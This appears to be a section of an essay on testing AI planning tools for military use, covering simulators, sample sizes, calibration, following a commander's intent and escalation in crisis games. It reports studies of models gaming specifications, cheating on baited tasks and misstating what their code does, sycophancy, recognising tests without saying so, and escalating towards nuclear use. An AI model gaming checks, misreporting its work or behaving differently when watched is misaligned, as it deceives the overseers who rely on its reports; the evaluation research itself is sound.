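Running a plan in a simulator at least produces an outcome. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) reports an early test of this kind at the US Army's research laboratory. The planner used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model of that time, with extracts from military doctrine in its instructions. The simulator was a version of the computer game StarCraft II adapted to represent tanks, infantry and aircraft. The mission was to cross a river by bridge, destroy the enemy and seize an objective. A plan earned 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed or sent back across a bridge.

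The best version scored on average 3.4 per cent below a human expert who played the scenario 15 times. That was impressive for a tool that wrote its plans in seconds, but the set-up favoured the tool. It received the position of every enemy unit, and the enemy followed a script in which its ground units moved to fixed defensive positions and fired at whatever came into range. Scores improved after two pieces of human advice, which the researchers had standardised for all plans, so the result partly reflects the knowledge of the human who knew to send the aircraft against the enemy's aircraft.

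The plans also lost more friendly units than the human or the rival programs did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this may be because their tool gave each unit a single order at the start, while the others gave orders throughout. The scoring partly hides these losses, because losing a friendly unit and destroying an enemy one add up to zero. They also told the model to explain why each plan was feasible, suitable, acceptable and distinguishable, which a military staff is supposed to check. The published scores come from the game, so they do not show whether those explanations were true.

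Testing a plan in a simulator is only as reliable as the simulator's model of combat. The Pentagon distinguishes two kinds of check on a simulator, as *Using the C4ISR Architecture Framework as a Tool to Facilitate VV&A* (2010) explains. Verification establishes that the program does what its designers specified, which it can do even if their theory of combat is false. Validation establishes how accurately the program represents the real world for its intended use.

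As early as 1991, Davis and Blumenthal told the Pentagon in *The Base of Sand Problem* that developers seldom verified or evaluated combat models well. They wanted staffs to use the models to explore possibilities rather than to get answers. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017), Pentagon simulations before the 1991 Gulf War reportedly predicted tens of thousands of US casualties, far more than occurred. The article found the same weakness in later models. One of them, the Joint Theater Level Simulation, calculated ground losses with equations that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. In their best-known form, each side loses troops at a rate proportional to the number of enemies firing at it. Lanchester devised the equations for air combat and did not think they applied on the ground.

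Other models multiply hit rates measured on firing ranges by factors based on judgement, so their results also depend on judgement. In a comment under the article, a reader who appears to be an Army analyst says the Army has been comparing its campaign models with the 2003 invasion of Iraq since 2007. If so, that is a real check, though against only one war. Validated models were still in short supply in 2022, according to a review that Probasco and colleagues cite.

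Suppose 70 per cent of a system's plans would work in reality, and a simulator passes 90 per cent of those but also 80 per cent of the plans that would fail. When a plan passes, the probability that it would work rises from 70 per cent to only 72. If the simulator passed just 20 per cent of the bad plans, a pass would raise the probability to 91 per cent. Without validation, nobody knows which of these simulators they have. Running it 10,000 times doesn't help, because more runs only give a more precise estimate of what the simulator predicts.

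Simulators are most trustworthy where physics decides the outcome and testers can check them against measurements. In the strait, a simple model of fuel and transit times would show that the plan for three convoys a day is unworkable, but it could not predict whether the neighbour would stay neutral.

### Comparing with past operations

Testers can also give a system the information a staff had on a past day and compare its advice with what followed. In the 1990s, the Dupuy Institute tested a combat model in a similar way, using battles from the First World War onwards. Its analysts ran each battle as it had been fought, with both sides rated equally effective. They used the result to work out what the ratings should have been, then ran the battle again with the new ratings. Only the first run is a fair test, because the second used knowledge of the real outcome.

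Recommendations are hard to test against historical records. If the system proposes something the commander did not do, nobody knows how it would have turned out, and if it proposes what the commander did, the commander may simply have been lucky. For this reason, Li and colleagues graded answers against checklists rather than history, even though they took their scenarios from real wars. Records are more useful for testing the parts of a plan that do not depend on the choice made, such as how often minehunters break down or how long refuelling takes in bad weather.

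| Method | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of experts | Tactical nonsense, missing steps, broken rules | Mistaken beliefs that the whole panel shares |
| AI judge with an expert checklist | Known types of omission, across thousands of plans | Anything the checklist leaves out |
| Simulator | Conflicts of time, distance, fuel and range | Whatever the simulator omits or gets wrong |
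| Past operations | False assumptions about weather, breakdowns and delays | The results of plans that nobody carried out |

The methods miss different errors, so a plan that passes several of them is better supported than one that passes the same test many times. For a convoy schedule, a fuel model could screen every plan, an AI judge could score those that remain, and a panel could grade a random sample of both the passes and the rejections.

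### How many trials are enough

Suppose a panel finds 97 of 100 independent plans viable. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 91 to 99 per cent, so the system's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 9 per cent. With 970 viable plans out of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 96 and 98 per cent. Testers should use an exact or Wilson interval, because the usual textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly this close to 100 per cent. For 97 out of 100, it gives an upper limit above 100 per cent.

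Very low failure rates take far more trials. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse with 95 per cent confidence, that probability has to be 5 per cent or less:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995

If a system completes n trials without a failure, testers can claim that its failure rate is below 3/n. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials, or about 4,700 if one of them fails. A commander might want a rate that low for the interceptor, where the crew has no time to check. Testers can generate 3,000 missile tracks by computer, but experts wrote only 10 problems for *MA-Bench*, and nobody can write 3,000 realistic campaigns. The same claim about campaign plans would therefore have no sound basis.

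The trials must also be independent, and plans for the same problem are not, because one oversight, such as ignoring cloud, can spoil many of them at once. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of plans by a "design effect":

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of plans per problem, and ρ is the correlation between the results of plans for the same problem. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the plans always pass or fail together. For the two fastest DASH-2 tools, m was about 300. If we assume ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 60.8, and each tool's 6,000 plans give about as much information as 99 independent plans. That number would be 376 if ρ were 0.05, and 40 if ρ were 0.5.

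| Problems | Plans per problem | Total plans | Worth, if ρ is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 56 |
| 20 | 300 | 6,000 | 99 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 556 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With 20 problems, the effective sample size can never exceed 100 (20 divided by 0.2, the correlation between plans for the same problem), however many plans the software writes. Even if all 6,000 plans were viable, the test would support only a claim that the failure rate was below about 3 per cent. Testers with a fixed budget should spend it on new problems.

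The same correction applies to the *COA-GPT* experiment. For each version of the tool, Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans and ran each one ten times, for 50 runs. The game is mostly deterministic, so the ten runs of each plan largely repeat each other. The 50 runs are therefore closer to five independent results, all from a single scenario.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues correctly average the repeated answers within each crisis and treat the ten crises as the sample. Their margin of error is about ±0.08 on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. If they had treated the 1,257 checklist items as independent, the margin would have appeared to be less than 0.03, and small gaps between models would have been mistaken for real differences.

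### Asking the same question twice

Repeated trials also measure consistency. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two officers who ask the same question may receive different advice. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) gave five models a fictional confrontation between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and asked what the president should do. The researchers collected 20 answers to the same question in each run and scored the difference between every pair, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. When they deliberately altered other texts, replacing words with synonyms scored 0.08 on average, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a difference in substance.

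All five models gave answers that differed in substance. In one pair from GPT-4, which scored 0.73, one answer advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. The other proposed spending $200 million on automated defences for the fleet and letting crews use flares and sound cannon against harassing boats. The researchers also turned off randomness in four OpenAI models and reworded the question in 20 ways without changing its meaning. The advice varied less than before, but still more than differences in phrasing would explain.

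Those models are now old, and the researchers used one main crisis. Different advice is also not necessarily bad, since two quite different plans may both be viable. But answers can vary outside crises too. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft's Copilot which military documents it could usefully summarise, and got a different list when they repeated the conversation on another day.

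Comparing a planning tool's plans is more informative than comparing their wording. In the strait scenario, a tester could phrase the convoy request in 20 ways, then count how many of the top-ranked plans are viable and how many different approaches they contain. If 14 plans recommend convoys and six recommend a mine-free lane, a commander who asks once sees only one of the two approaches. If all 20 recommend three convoys a day, the plans are consistent but none is viable.

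### Whether stated confidence is right

Some systems attach a confidence level to each recommendation. These levels are well calibrated if they match how often the plans work, so about 80 of every 100 plans marked 80 per cent should succeed. Suppose the strait system marks 100 schedules as 90 per cent certain, but only 70 are viable. Staff who checked only low-confidence plans would let the 30 unworkable schedules through.

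A system's figures can be well calibrated but give no help in deciding which plans to check. This happens, for example, if 70 per cent of all plans are viable and the system marks every plan "70 per cent". Testers need to report whether viable plans receive higher figures than unworkable ones, as well as whether the figures are right on average. Estimating the share of plans marked "90 per cent" that are viable, to within five percentage points, takes about 140 independent plans, and every other level needs its own sample.

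How a system phrases its confidence also matters. Probasco and colleagues contrast "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a report that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same warning signs. An analyst can check the second statement against the records and see how many cases it rests on.

Published tests provide little evidence about calibration. Li and colleagues mainly measure decision quality, legal compliance, recognition of legal limits and speed, while *MA-Bench* scores the content of the analysis. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026), who built an offline assistant for Brazilian Air Force analysts, say that evaluations should cover calibration, but their own pilot did not measure it. A buyer who wants to rely on a system's confidence levels will have to commission a calibration test.

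### What current models get wrong

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the checklist items right. The 97 per cent from DASH-3 is compatible with this result because it was the share of viable plans on a much narrower task. It is unclear how bad 62 per cent is, because the researchers did not obtain any human-written analyses for comparison. A planning team needs a week or more to write one.

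A keyword search of the judge's explanations classed 60 per cent of the missed requirements as omissions and under 2 per cent as incorrect or unsupported content, and left 28 per cent unclassified. In one crisis, a table named seven partner governments. Claude Opus 5 cited the table three times but referred only to "willing regional partners". Checking for false statements would not catch this omission, although an officer arranging overflight permission would need the names.

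Models met 58 per cent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49 per cent when they had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when they had to infer it. They were best at listing constraints (72 per cent) and worst at working out what the commander would need to know next (31 per cent). A staff could let the software list the constraints and spend its own time on the decisions ahead.

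Severity needs separate reporting. The benchmark assigns 9, 5 or 2 points to things that an analysis should contain, and deducts 5 or 9 for harmful moves, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact:

score = (points earned − points deducted) / points available

A typical checklist has about 110 items that earn points. If they average 5 points each, the maximum score is 550, and one of the gravest errors deducts 9 points, or less than 2 per cent of that. A thorough analysis could therefore contain several grave errors and still outscore a cautious one. The researchers avoid this problem by also publishing the error counts. By the AI judge's count, each analysis contained three to five harmful moves, about two of them critical. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, although it came fifth for coverage, and a commander might reasonably prefer it to the overall winner.

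Refusals also count as failures, because a tool that stops working in some crises is unreliable, however good its other answers are. In two of ten crises, a content filter cut off Claude Fable 5.1 mid-sentence without any message. This happened in every attempt at one crisis and in four of five attempts at the other.

A plan that breaks the law of war is not viable either. In the tests by Li and colleagues, compliance ranged from 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 per cent for the smallest Llama model, and disproportionate force was the most common violation. Models that identified the legal limits in a scenario usually complied with them, so staff may reduce violations by stating those limits in the request.

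Other recent tests measure knowledge instead of planning. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark on military doctrine and defence news. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models with 519 prompts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and reported critical gaps. In the Brazilian pilot, the assistant answered eight of ten multiple-choice questions correctly in about seven minutes. Four analysts with the same manual also scored eight, but took 26 minutes on average. With only ten questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the assistant's accuracy is about 44 to 97 per cent.

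Factual tests are easy to run and have answer keys, so they are useful for rejecting a model that does not know the rules of engagement. However, passing them is a poor reason to accept a model. In *MA-Bench*, the models were given all the documents and still missed two-thirds of the judgements they had to infer.

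## Testing whether recommendations follow the commander's intent

The strike on the neighbour's harbours would pass nearly every test of whether it would work. A fuel model would show that it was feasible, and it would score highly in a simulator that counts missile boats destroyed. An expert panel would stop it only if its members knew that the neighbour had to stay neutral. Testers therefore need to check separately whether a system pursues the commander's goal. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, take the White House memorandum's steerability requirement to mean AI that is "steerable to the commander's intent".

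### When the measure replaces the goal

A proxy measure is something easy to count that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. It works until people or programs start optimizing for the measure itself.

US commanders in Vietnam had no front line whose movement could show progress, so they counted enemy dead. Their strategy assumed the enemy would give up once it was losing soldiers faster than it could replace them, and they expected the body count to show how near that point was. Officers' careers came to depend on the number. In Operation Speedy Express, from December 1968 to May 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division reported nearly 10,900 enemy killed in the Mekong Delta but only 748 weapons captured. The Army's inspector general later estimated that the operation might have caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. For his book *The War Managers* (1977), the retired general Douglas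 Kinnard surveyed Army generals who had served in Vietnam, and most said the body count was often inflated.

Honest counting would have solved only part of the problem. Even with an exact figure, Washington could not have judged from it whether the South Vietnamese government would survive, which was the purpose of the war.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a similar fault in software. Overseers fine-tune a targeting system (train it further for its job) and unintentionally reward the wrong thing, so the system learns to prioritize easily confirmed, low-value targets over high-value ones.

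Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose trainers award one point for every successful strike that a drone later confirms. A supply truck in the open is worth 2 to the campaign, and drones confirm 90 per cent of strikes on trucks. A hidden command post is worth 10, but drones confirm only 20 per cent of those strikes. Ten strikes on trucks therefore earn 9 points on average and ten on command posts earn 2, although the command posts are worth five times as much. A system trained this way would rank trucks above command posts. Every truck on its list may be a real and lawful target, so an officer who checks the entries one at a time will not see that the ranking is wrong.

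To find such a fault, testers can build cases in which the plan that scores best on the measure is not the one that best serves the goal. Suppose a developer trained the strait planner on the number of ships that pass each day. The tester invents a day when the escorts can bring through either twelve small coasters or three loaded tankers. If the planner picks the coasters, the tester should ask the commander whether that is what an "open" strait means. If the commander has not thought about it, the test has also revealed a gap in the intent.

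### How a system comes to miss the goal

The truck problem is an example of specification gaming, in which a system does well on the objective as written while defeating its purpose. Current models do this in tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models tended to exploit loopholes slightly more often when they had more room to reason, though the effect varied widely between models. Giving a model more time to think therefore does not solve the problem. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model was supposed to search the web for obscure facts but recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers.

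*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick, tentative test in which models were given tasks that deliberately included an obvious shortcut. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about 30 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 about 10 per cent. Some of Fable's descriptions of its solutions misstated the numbers in its own code, and the tester at first mistook these cases for grading errors. None of the tasks was military, but a staff should be wary of treating a plan's written explanation as evidence that the plan is sound.

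Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the trainers reward the right thing. The system learns a different goal, which leads to the same behaviour as the right one throughout training but not in new conditions. In the best-known demonstration, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained a game-playing program to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest a military version, in which a system rewarded for decisions "coherent with existing doctrine" does badly against an enemy who uses irregular tactics. There is less evidence of goal misgeneralisation than of specification gaming in current language models, partly because a tester who sees a bad plan can seldom tell whether the system learned the wrong goal or lacks skill.

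Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. A sycophantic system might understate civilian harm because an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet 5 also generated remarks about being tested much more often, so some of the improvement may appear only in tests.

A model's recommendations can also reflect preferences that nobody asked for. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' own values shaped their answers without the models acknowledging it. In a planning tool, such values could consistently tilt recommendations towards caution, or towards escalation, which researchers study in crisis simulations.

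These faults need different fixes. Developers can correct a bad reward, or add more varied training cases in which the right goal and similar goals lead to different recommendations. A staff can reduce sycophancy without the developer's help by leaving the commander's favourite plan out of the request.

### Turning the intent into tests

The commander in the strait wants daily traffic, an open strait and a neutral neighbour. Before a tester can score a system against that intent, someone must turn it into statements that a plan either meets or fails.

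| Type of statement | Example in the strait | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | No attack on the neighbour's territory | Exclude any plan that breaks it |
| Hard limit | No warship in the neighbour's waters | Exclude any plan that breaks it |
| Hard limit | At least one convoy every day | Exclude any plan that breaks it |
| Weighted aims | Cargo delivered (5), friendly losses avoided (4), missiles saved for the last week (2) | Rank the remaining plans by weighted score |
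| Return condition | No viable plan meets every limit | Report the conflict and ask the commander |
| Return condition | The neighbour's forces fire on a convoy | Stop ranking and ask the commander |

In symbols, if aᵢ(p) is how well plan p serves aim i and wᵢ is the weight of that aim, the system should recommend the plan with the highest

Σ wᵢaᵢ(p)

among the plans that break no limit, unless a return condition applies.

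The limits can conflict. Suppose that on day 12 mines close the whole channel except for a southern strip inside the neighbour's waters. Either no merchant ship passes that day, or destroyers enter waters where a clash could bring the neighbour into the war. The intent forbids both outcomes and doesn't rank them. The correct output is therefore a question about which limit takes priority, and a tester should fail a system that confidently recommends the strip, even if the convoy would get through.

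Tests of return conditions should check both that the system refers a choice to the commander when it needs to and that it doesn't do so unnecessarily. A system that referred every choice would never break the intent, but it would be useless. The test set should therefore include plenty of ordinary days on which asking the commander counts as an error.

### The paired test

A system can satisfy such rules by accident. If it never sends a convoy through a neighbour's waters, it may avoid them because the neighbour is neutral, or it may have failed to consider the route. A paired test can distinguish these cases. The tester sends the same request twice, with identical forces, maps, weather and reports, and changes only the intent. The plan should change in the way the new intent requires. The tester then restores the original intent and changes an irrelevant detail, and the plan should stay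 the same.

Because answers vary from run to run, a single pair proves little. In the invented results below, the tester ran each version 20 times, each in a fresh conversation. All 20 answers to the original request recommended two convoys a day through the middle of the strait.

| Only change to the request | Feature counted in the top-ranked plan | Before | After | Should it change? | Result |
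|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every mention of the neighbour's neutrality from the intent | Route through the neighbour's waters, which is shorter | 0 | 14 | Yes | Pass |
| Put saving all four destroyers for a later operation first, even if traffic stops for three days | Two convoys a day | 20 | 17 | Yes | Fail |
| Rename the task force | Two convoys a day | 20 | 19 | No | Pass |
| Mention that the operations officer likes the southern route | Route through the neighbour's waters | 0 | 6 | No | Fail |

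The first row shows that the system can identify the southern route and avoids it because of the intent. In the second row, the system barely responds to a new priority and keeps putting the destroyers at risk. The last row tests for sycophancy, since one officer's preference is no reason to risk the neighbour's neutrality. A rise from 0 to 6 in 20 runs would occur by chance in only about one in 50 comparisons, but a fall from 20 to 19 could easily be chance.

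Let r be the share of intent changes that produce the required change of plan, and u the share of irrelevant changes that alter the plan. A perfect system has r = 1 and u = 0. Here both are 0.5, which is what a system would score on average if it tossed a coin to decide whether to change its plan. Testers should publish both figures, because a system that ignores the intent altogether has u = 0 and would look stable if they published only u. Four pairs from one scenario are far too few to judge the system.

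The tester has to write down the expected changes before running the test, and the commander or a deputy should approve them. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to find a reason why the intent required whatever the system produced.

### What DARPA learned from medics

The nearest precedent for the paired test comes from battlefield medicine. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents short cases in which a medic must choose between patients or treatments, with each choice labelled high or low on attributes such as fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert". A model passes if it picks the choice that matches the target its operator has set. In one case from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has worse injuries than another patient. The unadjusted system treated the thief first because of the injuries, but chose the other patient when the researchers changed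 only the target value. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) calls a set of such cases a steerable benchmark, because it measures whether a model can follow many trade-offs.

Much of this research belongs to In the Moment, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm. The programme's manager, Matt Turek, explained when it was announced that conventional evaluation requires people to agree on the right answer, which they don't in difficult decisions (DARPA, 2022). The programme therefore measures how closely an algorithm's choices match those of a particular person, and whether that person becomes more willing to delegate to the algorithm.

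The attributes changed as the work went on. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, began with ten people and three attributes: willingness to deny care, concern for patients' later quality of life, and priority for the mission. Their main experiments used quality of life and "volume of life", the weight that a medic gives to saving the greatest number. Each question showed two casualties and five possible actions. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used four others:

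- merit focus, or how far a patient's blame for the situation affects their priority
- affiliation focus, or preference for patients from the medic's own unit
- personal safety
- search or stay, the choice between looking for more casualties and treating those already found

The simplest way to score closeness is to put the person and the algorithm on the same scale for an attribute and subtract the distance between them from 1. Kitware (2025), a software company in the programme, used such a score and reported that its adjusted system beat the unadjusted one by 31 per cent on average. But a single average may not distinguish a medic who always takes a middle course from one who swings between extremes. Cohn and colleagues found that single-number targets confined scores to about 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1, even for algorithms they had built to match the target.

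They switched to comparing whole patterns of choices. From each person's answers they estimated a probability distribution P, did the same for the algorithm to get Q, and measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P‖M) is the average, over choices drawn from P, of the logarithm of P's probability divided by M's. With base-2 logarithms, the result runs from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with nothing in common. If a medic favours saving more lives in 80 per cent of cases, the divergence is about 0.03 when the algorithm does so in 60 per cent and about 0.28 when it does so in 20 per cent.

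Cohn and colleagues estimated that a reliable profile would take 30 to 50 questions per person for each scenario, but they asked far fewer and used statistical smoothing to fill in the pattern.

Their first full trial, with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, found no significant link between closeness and trust. They then showed participants an injury-severity score and the options the algorithm had rejected. In the next trial, closeness predicted trust and willingness to delegate for volume of life, but not for quality of life. Closeness predicted trust for both attributes only after they rescored the same trial with a new method. Because they chose that method after seeing a disappointing result, the finding needs confirmation on new data.

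McVay and colleagues later studied 64 military medical staff, using different attributes, and found a correlation of about 0.22 between closeness and trust, which accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in ratings. When participants had to choose, they preferred the aligned algorithm to the unadjusted one 85 per cent of the time. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, 85 per cent is also the programme's target for its second phase, up from 60 per cent.

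These results measure willingness to delegate, not whether delegating would be wise. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, tested 263 civilians without medical training and found that people trusted the AI more when it made the same choice they did. Explanations had the most effect on participants who already agreed with it. A commander with poor judgement might therefore place the most trust in a system that shares it. Cohn and colleagues recognise this danger and want doctrine to limit any personal adjustment.

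They also argue that the approach should carry over to command and control, rules of engagement and disaster relief, because those decisions are similarly fast and uncertain and involve conflicting values. They are right about the similarity, but a medic choosing one of five actions for two patients has a much smaller task than a staff devising a 30-day plan against an enemy. Each algorithm in these trials copied one person's habits, whereas a planning system should follow a commander's intent, which binds the whole force, including officers who would have chosen differently.

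There is some evidence that test results carry over from one setting to another within medicine. McVay and colleagues report that people's answers to the written questions predicted what they did in a freer virtual-reality exercise, such as the order in which they treated casualties. There is little evidence outside medicine. DARPA's *In the Moment* lists as a goal a theory that predicts delegation across domains, and Kitware is extending its work to cybersecurity. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes British trials in October 2025, but these also used triage, and it gives no results.

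A planning tool for the strait could easily reuse one part of Kitware's design. In Kitware's system, the language model only rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and ordinary arithmetic then picks the option closest to the target. In the planning tool, the model would rate each plan's risk to the neighbour's neutrality, and a short, readable program would apply the limits and weights. An officer could then see whether a bad recommendation came from a wrong rating or a wrong weight.

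### Intent that is unwritten or out of date

In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) doubts that commanders can use reliability tests to decide whether to act on a plan. These tests suit software that identifies vehicles, because somebody can check the answer. Nobody can know in advance whether a plan is right, and even the outcome may not settle the question, because a failed plan may have been the best available and a successful one may have relied on a false pattern in the data. Pfaff adds that ordinary staff work adjusts how a force pursues its goals, but changing conditions may make the goals themselves wrong. He would judge the whole team of people and machines by how well it understands its surroundings and adapts over repeated decisions.

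The objection can go further, because much of any commander's intent is unstated. The commander in the strait may never have said that sinking a boat full of the neighbour's fishermen would ruin the operation, since every officer on the staff knows it. A test built from the written intent would therefore not check whether a recommendation risks sinking such a boat.

The paired test answers part of Pfaff's case because it doesn't require anyone to know the right plan. People who disagree about how many convoys to run can still agree that the number should fall, or at least not rise, when saving the destroyers becomes the priority.

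Tacit intent is harder to capture, but a tester can bring some of it out by showing the commander two workable plans, asking which is worse and why, and adding the reason to the written limits. In the Moment did something similar with medics, and its estimate of 30 to 50 questions per scenario suggests how much questioning a full profile would require. Few commanders could spare the time during a campaign, so most of this work should be done during exercises, where deputies who know the commander well could answer some of the questions.

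To handle changes during a campaign, the staff can date each version of the intent and rerun the pairs whenever the commander issues a new one. Return conditions also help, but only with changes that somebody foresaw. If the neighbour begins supplying the enemy on day 20 and no condition covers this, a system that faithfully follows the day-one intent will get full marks for pursuing a goal that may no longer make sense. Pfaff is right that commanders and political leaders have to review the goal themselves. But his alternative assesses a team over repeated cycles of use and sets no pass mark, so it gives a buyer little help in choosing between two systems beforehand.

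### When a system recognises the test

All these tests assume that the system behaves the same way in real use as it does in testing. But a model that can tell it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, might behave differently during the test.

Current models are good at spotting tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, a model would rank the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company. Models rarely disclose that they have recognised a test, so a planning tool may recognise one without mentioning it. In UK government testing cited in O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed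 this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less settled. *Value Leakage* found that a note announcing an evaluation reduced bias in almost all the models it tested. But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was measuring changed its behaviour substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. The six OpenAI models they studied also did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so a test can make a system look worse than it is.

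The experiment by peralice fits that second finding. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating on one baited task from 34 to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Results from one model version may therefore not hold for the next.

Developers do not always report how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little indication of whether it made the model behave better or worse. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model so often remarked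 that it was being tested.

A paired test is easy to recognise, especially if the sentence about neutrality is the only unusual thing in a tidy, fictional request. Testers can make it less obvious by taking real, cluttered requests from an exercise and changing one sentence in each. They should also add a third version that states what the test is for. Suppose the system sends convoys through the neighbour's waters in 5 of 20 ordinary runs, but in none of 20 runs that begin "This is a test of whether plans respect neutrality". The ordinary runs are the better guide to what the staff will get, and the gap shows how much the system's behaviour changes when the request states the test's purpose. After fielding, the staff can compare both figures with the plans the system produces in daily work.

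## Testing for escalation and other strategic harm

A paired test compares a plan with the commander's intent on the day the system proposes it. It leaves out what the enemy, neighbouring states and allies would do next, and their reactions can make sound tactical advice strategically disastrous.

Suppose that on day 3 an enemy missile battery fires at a convoy, and the system recommends destroying the battery. On day 6 another battery fires, and the system recommends destroying the depot that supplies them all. On day 10 a missile damages a destroyer, and the system recommends bombing the headquarters in the enemy capital that ordered the launch. The aircraft can reach every target, none of the strikes touches the neighbour, and each is only somewhat more severe than the last. A reviewer who sees one plan at a time could approve all three, and a task force with orders to escort merchant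 ships would be bombing a capital within a week.

The depot may also be next to a crowded railway station, and the law of war forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain. An ally that lends the task force an airfield may withdraw permission to use it after the capital is hit. Tests of whether a plan would work miss such losses because they assume the airfield will stay available and end when the aircraft land.

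### How a crisis simulation works

To study these chains of moves, researchers have language models play governments in a crisis. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, built a design that later studies have copied:

1. **Roles.** One model plays eight nations, each with a colour for a name, a short history and a set of goals. Some of the nations want to overturn the existing order.
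2. **Menu.** Each nation picks up to three actions a turn from a list of 27, which runs from trade agreements to nuclear attack. It can also send messages.
3. **Turns.** A game lasts 14 simulated days. The model writes out its private reasoning before it acts, and the program then reveals every nation's moves at once.
4. **Consequences.** A separate language model summarises how the world has changed, and the summary goes into the next day's prompt.
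5. **Scoring.** Every action carries points for severity. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, who reran the game, give the range as −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

Simply adding up the escalation scores would let thirty peace offers cancel out one nuclear attack, so a report should also give the worst action in each game.

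Rivera and colleagues tested five models from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, starting from a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five escalated at first, even from the calm start, and tended to fall into arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst was GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained on human feedback to favour the kinds of answers people prefer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites similar results from 2025 for 12 newer models, in which stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk.

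### Comparing models with human experts

Human players escalate too, so these results alone do not show that a model gives worse advice than an officer would. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams to advise a US president during a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams facing the same two decisions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

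The models were less aggressive than the experts in some ways. All three were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon handle targeting.

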